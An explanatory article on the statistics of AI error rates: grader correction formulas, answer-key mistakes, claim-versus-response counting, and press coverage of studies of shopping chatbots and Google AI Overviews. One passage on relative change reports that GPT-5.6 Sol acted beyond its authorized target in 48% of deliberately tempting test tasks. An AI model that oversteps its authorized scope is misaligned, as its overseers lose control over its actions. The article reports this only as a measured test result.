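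The EBU tried to keep its 271 journalists consistent by giving them written and video briefings, with examples of minor and significant issues for each criterion, and by hiding the names of the assistants. Each broadcaster's project team then checked that every significant issue was supported by evidence and correctly classified. Such a check is better at removing false alarms than at finding faults that a journalist missed, so if anything it probably lowered the 45%.

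The share of responses with a significant issue still ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters, although they had all used the same 30 questions. Each broadcaster marked about 120 responses, so if the true rate had been 45% everywhere, chance variation would have left nearly all of the results between 36% and 54%. The assistants may have been worse in some languages, or some newsrooms may have been stricter. These explanations can't be separated, because the published counts contain one rating per response and each newsroom marked only its own responses. The EBU accepts that differences in how broadcasters applied the scale probably contributed, and warns against ranking countries or languages. A tester could measure differences in strictness by having several newsrooms mark the same hundred responses.

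Comparisons are safer when the graders work for the same organization. BBC journalists found significant issues in 51% of 362 responses in an earlier test in December 2024, and in 37% of 237 responses in 2025. The drop of 14 points has a margin of error of about 8, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But some of the improvement may come from easier questions. The second test had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which the assistants handle less well, because the broadcasters had to agree on the questions further in advance. The BBC also used paid versions of several assistants in the first test and free versions in the second, which may have made the improvement look smaller.

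A checklist like Saturn's should produce better agreement among graders than a scale like the EBU's, since it is easier to check whether an answer mentions a deadline than whether it could materially mislead somebody. But the tester then has to make the judgment earlier, when deciding what goes on the list. If the list is too long, the graders will agree on a result that is too harsh.

### Correcting for an AI grader's mistakes

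Many testers use an AI grader instead of people, as the startup Oumi did in its test of Google's AI Overviews. In this method, which researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge", the tester gives the grader the question, the response, and an answer key or rubric, and the grader returns a verdict. Many testers publish these verdicts as fact.

An AI grader makes two kinds of mistake. It passes some wrong answers and fails some right ones. Let e be the true error rate, s the share of wrong answers that the grader catches, and f the share of right answers that it fails. Then

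observed error = s·e + f·(1 − e)

The first term is the wrong answers that the grader catches, and the second is the right answers that it fails by mistake. Solving for the true error rate gives

e = (observed error − f) / (s − f)

If a grader marks 9% of answers wrong, and it catches 95% of wrong answers but also fails 3% of right ones, the true error rate is (0.09 − 0.03)/(0.95 − 0.03), or about 6.5%. More than a quarter of the reported error rate comes from grading mistakes. Even a grader that sounds this accurate produces many false alarms, because right answers are so much more common than wrong ones.

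Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI graders and shows that an imperfect grader makes weak models look better than they are and strong models look worse. In the paper's example, a grader that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones overstates the accuracy of any model whose true accuracy is below 75% and understates it for any model above that.

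The more careful grader in the 9% example has its turning point at a true error rate of 37.5%.

| True error rate | Observed error rate | Share of observed errors that are really right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49.0% | 3% |
| 20% | 21.4% | 11% |
| 6.5% | 9.0% | 31% |
| 2% | 4.8% | 61% |
| 0% | 3.0% | 100% |

The grader's mistakes nearly cancel out for a model that is wrong half the time. If the model is wrong only 2% of the time, the observed error rate is 4.8%, more than double the true rate. Cutting the true rate to 1% would halve the number of wrong answers, but the observed rate would only fall to 3.9%.

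A tester has to know s and f to use the correction. To estimate them, Lee and colleagues recommend having people mark a sample, which they call a calibration set, of the same kind of answers that the AI grader has marked. The sample is never perfectly representative, so the estimates of s and f have margins of error, and the margin for the corrected rate has to include them.

Suppose the 9% comes from 4,326 answers, the number of questions in SimpleQA. The usual formula gives a margin of about ±0.9 points. If the tester estimated s from 100 wrong answers and f from 100 right ones, Lee and colleagues' method gives a corrected rate of 6.5% with a margin of about ±3.5 points. Marking another 10,000 answers with the AI grader would barely narrow that margin, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human-marked sample.

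A tester can narrow the margin by choosing how many right and wrong answers to include in that sample. For a strong model, f matters much more than s, because the grader has many more chances to fail a right answer. With 180 right answers and 20 wrong ones in the sample, the margin falls to about ±2.8 points for the same amount of human work. Lee and colleagues propose starting with a pilot sample, for example ten answers of each kind, and using the result to decide how to divide the rest.

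The formula can give a negative error rate when the grader reports very few errors. If the same grader reported 2% errors, the corrected rate would be −1%. Lee and colleagues set such results to zero, but a negative result is mainly a sign that f is uncertain, or that it was lower on this test than on the sample.

### One grader, two models

In a comparison of two models, the formula can use the same s and f for both only if the grader is equally reliable on both. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that it often is not.

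Suppose two models each get 10% of answers wrong, but the second writes in a rambling style that confuses the grader. The grader fails 3% of the first model's right answers and 6% of the second's, so the measured error rates are 12.2% and 14.9%. A tester who measured that failure rate only on the first model and used it to correct both results would get 10.0% and 12.9%. The correction fixes the first figure but leaves a false gap of almost 3 points between two equally accurate models.

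Fiedler summarizes a grader's quality as s − f, known as Youden's J. A perfect grader scores 1, and one that fails right and wrong answers at the same rate scores 0. The grader in the 9% example scores 0.92. Fiedler tested two real AI graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, on answers that two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro.

| Subject | AI grader | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
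|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Mistral Large was barely better than chance at grading Gemma 3's biology answers. Gemma 4 was also much worse at grading these answers than Qwen's, even though it is in the same model family as Gemma 3. Because both graders had this difficulty, similarity between grader and model is unlikely to explain it fully. In the worse of the two subjects, applying the same correction to both models gave a confident but wrong result, in which the better model appeared to be the worse one.

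These graders are much weaker than those a laboratory would use in late 2026, and the gaps should be smaller for a strong grader with a clear answer key. But the correction divides by J, so any remaining gap grows as J falls. In one of Fiedler's simulations, where J was 0.3 for the first model and 0.6 for the second, the corrected comparison was worse than the uncorrected one.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model separately, with a margin of error, before anyone trusts a corrected comparison. This reduces the cost advantage of AI graders, because people have to mark a sample of every model's answers. Testers can also use these samples for a different correction. The simplest version starts with the AI grader's error rate on all the answers and subtracts the difference between the AI and human rates on the sample. If the AI grader marks 12% of all answers wrong, and 11% of a sample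 in which people marked 8% wrong, the corrected rate is 9%. More refined versions stayed fairly reliable in the simulations even when J was low.

### Mistakes in the answer key

Lee and colleagues treat the human marks as the truth. But if the human and AI graders use the same faulty answer key, both will mark the same right answers wrong, and the correction will not fix those mistakes.

OpenAI took more care over the answer key for its SimpleQA benchmark than most testers do. After two annotators had agreed on every answer, Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions, and 94.4% of those answers matched the key. About half of the mismatches were mistakes by the third person or the grader, and the rest came from ambiguous questions or from sources that contradicted each other. Wei and colleagues therefore estimated that about 3% of the benchmark was faulty.

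Haas and colleagues found enough problems in SimpleQA to build a revised version, SimpleQA Verified. They corrected or removed questions with wrong answers, dropped near-duplicates, reconciled conflicting sources, balanced the topics, and improved the instructions for the AI grader. Because they changed the mix of questions as well as the answer key, the difference between a model's scores on the two versions doesn't measure how many errors the original key contained.

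A faulty answer key has much the same effect as an AI grader that fails some right answers. If 3% of the key's entries are wrong, a model with a true error rate of 50% will appear to be wrong 51.5% of the time, which hardly matters. But a model with a true error rate of 1% will appear to be wrong about 4% of the time, and three-quarters of its apparent errors will be correct answers. A key that was good enough for one generation of models can therefore be nearly useless for ranking a later, more accurate one.

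If 3% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, a model can score above 97% only by giving some of the same wrong answers, so a higher score can be a bad sign. The model might match the key's errors because it learned from the same mistaken web page as the person who wrote the key, or because the benchmark was in its training data.

Suppose a model attempts 50 research calculations in physics and four of its answers are initially marked wrong. If a recheck finds that three of the four were right and that the errors were in the physicists' solutions, the error rate falls from 8% to 2%. A reader who saw only the first rate would think the model four times as unreliable as it was.

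Rechecking failures takes the least work when a model has few of them, which is also when it matters most. If a model fails 4 of 50 questions, an expert has only four answers to recheck, and a good share of those failures may be due to errors in the answer key. If a model fails half of a large benchmark, rechecking every failure is a lot of work and would change the result very little. Rechecking is also easier in physics than in news or personal finance, because two experts can usually agree eventually on whether a calculation is right but may never agree on whether an omission is material.

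Rechecking only the failures introduces a bias, because it can only lower the error rate. An answer that repeats a mistake in the key passes, and nobody rechecks it. A tester should also recheck a random sample of the answers that passed, and regrade every model in the comparison whenever the key is corrected.

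## Counting by claim, by answer or by question

The same mistakes usually give a higher error rate when the tester counts whole answers instead of single claims. Suppose four chatbots each answer the same ten questions, and every answer contains 30 factual claims. The graders find 24 wrong claims out of 1,200, an error rate of 2%. Those wrong claims appear in 12 of the 40 answers (30%), which cover 8 of the ten questions (80%).

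| Unit | Count | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that are wrong | 24 of 1,200 | 2% |
| Answers with at least one wrong claim | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Questions that at least one chatbot got partly wrong | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Chatbots that made at least one mistake | 4 of 4 | 100% |

The 2% figure is useful to someone who needs a single detail, and the 30% figure to someone who will act on a whole answer. The 80% figure matters only to someone who asks all four chatbots every question, which few people do.

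If each claim has a probability p of being wrong, independently of the others, the share of answers with at least one wrong claim among n is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2% of claims are wrong, the formula gives the share of answers with at least one error as 18% for answers with 10 claims, 45% for 30 claims and 87% for 100. The formula also converts a rate per answer into a rate per user. If 2% of answers contain an error, someone who asks 100 questions has an 87% chance of getting at least one answer with an error.

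Independence is a strong assumption because mistakes often occur together. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get most of a biography wrong. In the table, errors cluster, so 30% of answers contain at least one, rather than the 45% the formula predicts. Without the assumption, a 2% error rate per claim could mean that the share of 30-claim answers containing an error is anywhere from 2% (if the bad answers are wrong throughout) to 60% (if no answer has more than one error). The average number of wrong claims per answer is 30 × 2% = 0.6 in every case.

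The choice of unit can also reverse a ranking. If one model makes 10 claims per answer and gets 4% of them wrong, the formula gives 34% as the share of its answers with at least one error. For a model that makes 40 claims per answer and gets 2% wrong, the share is 55%. A model can also lower its rate per claim by padding. Adding ten obvious truths to an answer with ten claims and one mistake cuts the rate from 10% to 5% without correcting the mistake. Anyone who publishes a rate per claim should therefore also publish the average number of claims per answer and explain how the grader divided the text into claims.

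### How a shopping study reached 86%

Product.ai's study of September 2026 counted by question. The company put 220 questions about products such as laptops, mattresses and sunscreen to the free and paid tiers of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. It asked each question five times on each of the eight services, which makes 40 responses per question and 8,800 in all. Product.ai collected 8,794.

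The News International reported that a question counted towards the 86% if it produced a repeatable conflict on any easily checked detail. The study's examples, which Cawley quotes, are contradictory prices, outdated products presented as current, and specifications the chatbots disagreed on. If seven services always give the right price for a laptop and the eighth always gives a wrong one, the question has a conflict even though 35 of the 40 responses are right. If this happened on every question, the conflict rate would be 100%, while 12.5% of responses would be wrong.

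Cawley nevertheless reported that the models "are wrong 86% of the time". The 86% was the share of questions that produced a disagreement, not the share of answers that were wrong. In the same study, 85% of the 913 prices that could be checked matched the current listing.

Both results can hold because each question gave the chatbots many chances to disagree. If each question involves three checkable details, and each of the four chatbots independently gets 15% of details wrong, there are 12 chances of a mistake per question, and at least one chatbot will be wrong on 1 − 0.85¹² = 86% of questions. The exact match with the published conflict rate is a coincidence. The calculation treats the free and paid tiers of a chatbot as one, ignores the five runs, and assumes that specifications are as hard as prices, but it shows that an ordinary error rate per detail can produce a conflict rate this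 high. Neither published figure is the share of the 8,794 responses that contained an error.

The number of details may also explain why questions that compared two products produced conflicts 97% of the time, against 75% for simple factual questions. If the details of one product lead to a conflict 75% of the time, the details of two products would do so 1 − 0.25² = 94% of the time, even if the chatbots are no worse at comparing than at looking things up.

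Cawley also writes that the models were off by a median of $300 on expensive items. That median covers only the wrong prices, about 137 of the 913. The median error over all 913 was zero, since most prices were exactly right. Still, the $300 figure means that wrong prices were usually off by enough to matter. Product.ai's researchers found almost nothing between "exactly right and badly wrong".

The results for each service would be more useful to a shopper who uses only one chatbot. The rate of "costly errors" ranged from 14% for paid Perplexity to 56% for free Gemini. Claude's rate was 44% for the free version and 21% for the paid one, while paid Gemini's was still 54%. The News International doesn't explain what made an error costly or what the percentages are shares of, so it is hard to say how often a shopper would lose money. Free Gemini also contradicted itself most often, 29% of the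 time.

### When a disagreement is not an error

Two chatbots can give different prices and both be right, for example if one quotes the monthly plan and the other the annual one. BeSeenByAI, a company that helps businesses get cited by chatbots, checked how often this happens. It asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity what each brand cost for 136 business websites that showed no price to an automated reader. According to The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026), the assistants gave different numbers for 38 sites, or 39.2% of those where the answers could be compared. The researchers then checked all 38 by hand.

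| Reason for the disagreement | Sites |
|---|---|
| Different plans or billing periods | 17 |
| Wrong number for the right company | 10 |
| A different business with the same name | 6 |
| Effectively the same price | 4 |
| The researchers' own data error | 1 |

The assistants in BeSeenByAI's test disagreed on 38 sites, or 39.2%, which implies that 97 sites were comparable. At least one assistant made a real mistake on 16 of them, or about 16%. If only one assistant was at fault each time, between 5% and 8% of the answers were wrong, depending on whether two or three assistants had named a price. These figures leave out cases where the assistants agreed on the same wrong price. BeSeenByAI also ran the test only once and chose sites where the price was hard to find. Still, fewer than half of the disagreements involved a real mistake, which is a good reason not to read Product.ai's conflicts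 as errors. Product.ai counts only repeatable conflicts, which excludes one-off slips but not conflicts caused by a chatbot that always quotes the annual plan.

AIBuilder Marketplace's *8 of 17 AI answers quoted a price we could not find* (2026) handles the same problem better by giving both the count and the denominator in its headline. The site, which lists business software, compared every amount in chatbot answers with the vendor's pricing page from the same morning. It warns that a price missing from that page may still be correct, because it could come from a help article, another region, or an annual price converted to a monthly one. With 17 answers, the margin of error is about ±24 percentage points, so the result is only a rough indication.

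The October article in The News International repeated Product.ai's 86%, but said the questions had created an "identical factual dispute" in the four chatbots, where the original had "repeatable". A reader of the article could easily think that all four had made the same mistake.

### What Product.ai sells

The press release *Demand.io Becomes Product.ai, Launching Axiomatic Intelligence as the Truth Layer for Commerce* (2026) explains the company's interest in the result. Product.ai runs its own shopping assistant, owns the coupon service SimplyCodes, and earns affiliate commissions, which merchants pay when a recommendation leads to a sale. In the release, it criticizes larger companies' assistants as unable to tell a customer not to buy, and announces plans to sell verified product information to online stores and the makers of AI agents.

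Product.ai's method is to have several leading AI models research a product separately and then test their findings against each other. A study that finds frequent disagreement between leading models is therefore close to an advertisement for this method. This may explain why Product.ai led with the conflict rate rather than the 85% of prices that were right, though it doesn't cast doubt on the 8,794 responses.

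Dakota Nunley, who heads search products at the company, advises shoppers to confirm what a chatbot tells them with several other chatbots or on the manufacturer's website. The website is the better check because, by the study's count, several chatbots will usually give conflicting answers, and the shopper then has to settle the conflict some other way.

In a Product.ai survey reported by Business Journal Daily, 86% of shoppers who use AI said they check its recommendation against another source before buying. This figure is easy to confuse with the other 86% that Product.ai published. If it is even roughly true, far fewer people act on a wrong price than receive one.

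### Claims and responses in OpenAI's system cards

When AI laboratories release a major model, they publish a system card describing the model's tests and known risks. OpenAI's cards have reported hallucination both as the share of claims that are wrong and as the share of responses with at least one major factual error.

*OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025), an article published on the model's launch day in August, reports that 9.6% of GPT-5's claims were incorrect, against 12.9% for GPT-4o. It concludes that roughly one in ten responses could contain hallucinations, which would follow if each response contained a single claim. If each contained ten claims and errors were independent, 64% of responses would contain at least one error. The share with a serious error could still be near one in ten, because mistakes cluster and many are minor, but a rate per claim isn't enough to establish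 that.

The card for GPT-5.2 gave both measures for three models that reason at length before answering, as the AI news site Aigazine reported. OpenAI tested the models on prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations and used an AI grader with web access.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
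| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The error rate per response is about six or seven times the rate per claim for every model. GPT-5.2 Thinking gets fewer than one claim in 100 wrong, but about one response in 17 contains a major error. Both figures are true, so a company could advertise the first to reassure customers and a critic could cite the second. Someone who asks ten questions a week would have a 45% chance each week of getting at least one response with a major error, if the errors are independent and the questions are typical.

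If the AI grader wrongly failed only 0.5% of correct claims, that would account for more than half of the 0.8%.

By September 2026 OpenAI was also testing its models on cases that users had flagged. The hallucinations section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a single subsection, "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users". Such cases help show whether a developer has fixed known problems, but an error rate on them can't be compared with the 0.8% or the 5.8%, because people flag the responses that look wrong. OpenAI gives a similar warning in its GPT-5.6 card about its tests for disallowed content, which it built around cases that its models handled badly.

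Testing on flagged cases can also exaggerate progress. Suppose users flag a model's wrong answers, and a tester later puts the same questions to the same model. Some of the new answers will be right by chance. If half are, the error rate on the flagged cases falls from 100% to 50% although the model has not changed. A fair comparison therefore needs fresh answers from both the old model and the new one.

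### Relative and absolute change

"Half as many errors" can mean that the error rate fell from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%. Both are relative reductions of 50%, but the first is an absolute reduction of 20 percentage points, or 200 fewer errors per 1,000 answers, while the second is a reduction of 1 point, or 10 fewer errors.

Engineers have good reason to care about relative change, because halving a low error rate may be harder than halving a high one. A customer deciding whether to pay for an upgrade needs the absolute change, and someone deciding whether to trust the new model needs the remaining error rate. A chatbot whose error rate on tax questions falls from 40% to 20% has halved its errors but is still too unreliable to give tax advice.

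Aigazine reports that hallucinations dropped by "roughly 30 to 40 percent" with GPT-5.2, a figure that can be checked because OpenAI published the starting rates. Compared with GPT-5.1 Thinking, the share of responses with a major error fell by 34%, from 8.8% to 5.8%, a drop of 3 percentage points. The share of claims that were incorrect fell by 47%, but only by 0.7 percentage points.

The result also depends on which older model the new one is compared with. GPT-5.1 Thinking had done worse than GPT-5 Thinking on both measures, so part of the improvement made up for that decline. From GPT-5 Thinking to the new model, incorrect claims fell by 27% and responses with a major error by 21%. A company can nearly always justify comparing a new model with its immediate predecessor, but that comparison overstates progress whenever the predecessor was worse than the model before it.

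OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives both models' rates on a test of behavior. When faced with a difficult or impossible task, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target it was authorized to act on in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. Giving both rates is clearer than reporting "100% fewer violations". But the tasks were designed to tempt the model, so the 48% doesn't measure how often GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in normal use. If the 0% comes from 100 attempts, the true rate on such tasks could still be almost 4%.

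### Counts without a denominator

Some widely quoted figures are counts rather than rates. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains a public database of court decisions about filings that contained material invented by AI, mostly citations of nonexistent cases. It had several hundred entries by late 2025. The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023 over a brief that cited cases that ChatGPT had invented.

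The database is good evidence that lawyers and people representing themselves have repeatedly filed AI-invented citations in many countries. It also records how courts respond. Its total is a minimum, since some invented citations surely go unnoticed. But the database can't show how likely a chatbot is to invent a citation, because nobody has counted the filings that people prepared with AI and got right. Full Fact's list of 39 major errors had the same limitation.

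The number of new database entries in a year is roughly the number of filings prepared with AI, times the share with an invented citation, times the share of those that a court notices and the database records. Here are two hypothetical years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filings prepared with AI | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Share with an invented citation | 1% | 0.5% |
| Share caught and recorded | 20% | 40% |
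| New entries | 200 | 1,000 |

The error rate halves, but the count rises fivefold because more people use AI and because judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look for fake cases. A journalist who saw only the bottom row might well report that AI is getting worse at law. The real trend could be better or worse than this, and the count alone is not enough to determine it.

Shares within the database have a similar weakness. If most entries involve people without lawyers, those people may be more careless than lawyers, but they may also use chatbots more or get caught more often. A count of decisions also doesn't show how many citations were fake, because one decision may concern a single fake citation or dozens.

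A court system could estimate the share of all filings that contain an invented citation by drawing 1,000 filings at random and checking every citation in them. This would be tedious but not difficult, since the checker only has to confirm that each cited case exists. The court would also have to find out which filings were prepared with AI to get the share among those, which is closer to what a lawyer choosing a tool wants to know.

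## How the press reported one test of Google's AI Overviews

Journalists can turn an error rate into a count by multiplying it by the number of times people use the product. In April 2026 The New York Times did this with a test of Google's AI Overviews. The startup Oumi had run the 4,326 questions in OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark through Google Search. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* reports that the overviews were correct 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved them from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Other outlets that repeated the story converted the remaining 9% into counts ranging from thousands of wrong answers a day to five trillion.

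### How Oumi ran the test

*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), on the company's site, describes the method. For each question, a program opened a browser and searched Google. If no overview appeared, it waited a minute and tried again, several times if necessary. It then expanded the overview, took a screenshot, and read the words with text-recognition software. It also downloaded the cited pages and looked for the exact passage each link pointed to.

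GPT-5 compared each overview with SimpleQA's answer key. Oumi's own tool, HallOumi++, checked whether the cited passages supported each claim in the overview. A person then checked a small sample of these verdicts.

GPT-5 graded only the fact the question asked for. In one of the Times' examples, Google correctly gave the age at which the baseball pitcher Dick Drago died but got the date of his death wrong. If the question asked for the age, that overview counted as correct. The share of overviews containing any false statement is therefore probably higher than 9%.

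Oumi sells tools for building custom AI models, and Webb's article invites readers to build something like HallOumi on Oumi's platform. The Times had approached Oumi after coming across HallOumi. A finding that overviews often lack support is good advertising for a tool that checks support. Oumi's commercial interest had less room to affect the accuracy figure, which relies on OpenAI's questions and model.

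Webb's headline is also hard to match to the results. Webb calls an overview trustworthy if it is correct and the cited passages support every claim. 39% met that definition, so 61% were untrustworthy, not 50%. The headline's 50% presumably refers to the 52% that were correct but contained at least one unsupported claim.

### How many overviews each percentage rests on

Most articles gave the sample as 4,326 searches. Oumi's charts use far fewer, because Oumi analyzed an overview only if every citation linked to a specific passage that the program could find.

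| Result | Base in Oumi's charts |
|---|---|
| 91% correct in February | 1,609 overviews |
| 39% correct and fully supported in February | the same 1,609 overviews |
| 67% of claims supported in February | 4,876 claims in those overviews |
| Changes between October and February | 158 questions usable in both rounds |
| 85% correct in October | not published |

The margin of error for the 91% is ±1.4 points with 1,609 overviews, and would have been ±0.9 with 4,326. That small difference matters less than the fact that Oumi left out 63% of the questions. Google may have done better or worse on those, and the margin doesn't account for that.

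October's base was probably much smaller than February's. About 37% of the questions were usable in February. If that also held for the questions usable in October, an overlap of 158 implies that there were only about 425 of them. (Oumi may have calculated the 85% from a larger set, since grading correctness doesn't require the cited pages.)

On the 158 questions that Oumi could compare directly, accuracy rose from 89% to 94%. The drop from about 17 wrong answers to 9 or 10 could be chance, but accuracy rose by a similar amount on the larger sets, from 85% to 91%, so a real improvement is likely. It is less clear how much of the improvement is due to Gemini 3, because Digital Today reports that Google picks a model to suit each query and sometimes uses a lighter, cheaper one, and the web pages behind the answers may also have changed in four months.

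### The decline in sourcing

On the same 158 questions, the share of overviews that were correct but contained an unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%, while the share that were correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. Chance is unlikely to explain these changes, because the margin of error would be about 11 points even if the two rounds had used unrelated questions.

However, some of the decline could come from longer answers. If the cited passages have an 80% chance of supporting each claim, independent of the other claims, they fully support 51% of overviews with three claims and 41% of those with four. Webb doesn't report how many claims the overviews contained in October, so nobody outside Oumi can check whether length contributed to the decline.

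Search Engine Land and Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, both gave the 37% and 56% as shares of correct answers. In Oumi's chart they are shares of all 158 overviews. As shares of the correct overviews, they would be 42% and 60%. TechSpot called them shares of searches, which is closer. Chandler also wrote that the sources didn't support what the overviews asserted, but an overview counted as unsupported if even one detail lacked support.

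The level of support is less certain than the decline. Oumi compared claims only with the passages that Google linked to, so a claim supported elsewhere on the same page counted as unsupported. Webb accepts that Gemini may have used other text, but still calls the unsupported third of claims "hallucinated". *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) compared claims with the full text of the cited pages and found 11% unsupported. It also used trending searches and a different AI grader, so checking full pages may not explain the whole difference.

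The two studies produced similar results when whole overviews are counted. Xu and colleagues found that 42% of overviews had every claim supported, while Oumi found that 39% were both fully supported and correct. The overviews in Xu's study contained about 13 claims each, compared with about three in Oumi's, so they had far more chances to include an unsupported claim.

HallOumi may also be too strict. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) used the public version on Google's answers to health questions and checked 100 of its verdicts by hand. The human coders agreed with 81 of them. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, the coders found support where HallOumi didn't. Correcting for this raised the share of supported statements in their study from 47% to 57%.

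If Oumi's tool made the same mistakes at the same rates, its 67% would become about 86%. But Oumi used a newer version, which it describes as more accurate. On 25 correct overviews, Webb reports no false positives and about 3% false negatives. If a false negative is a supported claim marked as unsupported, correcting for these would raise the 67% only to about 69%. That sample is small, though, and the true figure could well lie between 69% and 86%.

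Several articles blamed the errors on the kinds of sites Google cited. Facebook was the second most common of 5,380 sources and Reddit the fourth. Facebook appeared in 5% of correct answers and 7% of incorrect ones. If these percentages come from Oumi's February sample, which contained only 137 incorrect overviews, 7% is about ten overviews, and the gap between 5% and 7% could easily be due to chance.

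### Google's objections

Google spokesperson Ned Adriance told the Times that the study had "serious holes". *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (Ortiz, 2026) quotes a fuller statement, in which Google objects that the questions don't reflect real searches, that the benchmark is full of errors, and that Oumi used one AI to grade another.

Google is right that the questions are unrepresentative. OpenAI built SimpleQA to be hard, so Google would probably do better on easier questions. But many real searches ask for advice, which often has no single short answer. Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mark Google's health overviews against rubrics written by physicians. On a general check, 93% contained no factual error. Where physicians had named specific inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid, 22% of overviews contained at least one such claim. The error rate on real searches could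 therefore be lower or higher than 9%, depending on what people ask and what counts as an error.

Maarten Sap, who studies language processing at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that the objection was "somewhat valid" but that outside tests are crucial to avoid conflicts of interest. David Bader of the New Jersey Institute of Technology pointed out that Google had not published comprehensive, independently verified accuracy data. Google could address its objection by letting outsiders grade the overviews for a random sample of real searches, with personal details removed.

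The complaint about the answer key is stronger than Oumi's reply to it. OpenAI itself estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA was faulty. If Google gave the true answer to those questions, a third of the answers marked wrong were correct. Google prefers SimpleQA Verified, its own cleaned-up version. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about 3 points, and asks whether Oumi should be faulted for not testing Google on a dataset that Google made.

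A three-point difference is large for a product that is wrong 9% of the time, though it is small for a model answering from memory, such as Gemini 3 without search, which was wrong 28% of the time in Google's own tests. SimpleQA Verified keeps about 1,000 of the original questions, so roughly 370 should be among the 1,609. Oumi could have regraded those with the corrected answers, without running a new test, and published the result with a margin of about ±3 points.

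The objection to AI grading is partly right. Checking a short answer against a key is an easy task for GPT-5, but a grader that marks 3% of right answers wrong would add almost 3 percentage points to the error rate. Webb replies that Google uses AI graders too and that a human check measured the graders' mistakes, but gives the results of that check only for HallOumi. The article also calls the correctness grader GPT-5 in one place and GPT-4 in another.

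If the answer key and the grader were each wrong on 3% of questions, those mistakes would together account for nearly 6 of the 9 percentage points in the reported error rate. Nobody has measured how often either is wrong on Oumi's sample, so this only indicates how much their mistakes could matter. The true error rate on these questions is probably somewhat below 9%.

### Multiplying by five trillion searches

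The Times combined the error rate with Google's volume of more than five trillion searches a year. The full calculation has three parts:

wrong answers per hour = searches per hour × share of searches with an overview × error rate

Five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour. If every search shows an overview and 9% of overviews are wrong, Google gives about 51 million wrong answers an hour. If half of searches show an overview, the figure is about 26 million.

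Only Google knows what share of searches show an AI Overview. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and got an overview for 13.7% of them, which would mean about 7 million wrong answers an hour. The share was 65% for queries phrased as questions and under 10% for the rest. About half of the queries were about sports, so they are not typical. Wash, in *The Rise (and Perils) of AI Summaries in Search Engine Results*, cites a tracker that found overviews for 60% of its keywords in January 2026, which would mean about 31 million wrong answers an hour. Agnoli and colleagues got overviews for 96% of their health questions.

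The calculation also assumes that AI Overviews are wrong as often on ordinary searches as on SimpleQA. If half of ordinary searches showed an overview and 3% of those overviews were wrong, there would be about 9 million wrong answers an hour, a sixth of the 51 million.

The outlets mostly started from the same two numbers. Search Engine Land, Ortiz's article and Landymore's *Analysis Finds That Google's AI Overviews Are Providing Misinformation at a Scale* repeat the New York Times' figure of "tens of millions" an hour. Others, including The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, give different figures. The table gives the assumptions that would reproduce each figure.

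| Wrong answers | Outlet or author | Assumptions that reproduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of millions an hour | Search Engine Land, Ortiz, Landymore | 9% wrong, overviews on half or all of searches |
| More than 57 million an hour | TechSpot | 10% wrong, overviews on all searches |
| 616.4 million a day | Chandler | 9% wrong, overviews on half of searches |
| Millions an hour | The Decoder, Digital Today | 9% wrong, overviews on under a fifth of searches |
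| Tens of millions a day | Digital Today | 9% wrong, overviews on under 8% of searches |
| Millions a day | Search Engine Land, subheading | 9% wrong, overviews on under 1% of searches |

Chandler's 616 million per day comes to about 26 million per hour, less than half of TechSpot's 57 million, even though Chandler's published number is more than ten times as large. Chandler helpfully states the assumption that half of searches show an overview. Ortiz warns that the counts are hard to pin down because not every search shows one. The other articles in the table don't mention this.

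TechSpot's 57 million comes from rounding 9% up to "one in 10" before multiplying, which adds almost 6 million wrong answers an hour.

"Millions an hour" is probably loose wording for tens of millions, since neither The Decoder nor Digital Today gives a lower share of searches. It may happen to be closer to the truth, because it fits the 13.7% that Xu and colleagues found. The daily figures are harder to defend. Search Engine Land's subheading gives "millions" of wrong answers every day, but its text gives tens of millions every hour, which is at least 240 million a day. A Times Now headline, in a list of coverage published by Oumi, gives an even lower figure of "thousands" of incorrect answers daily.

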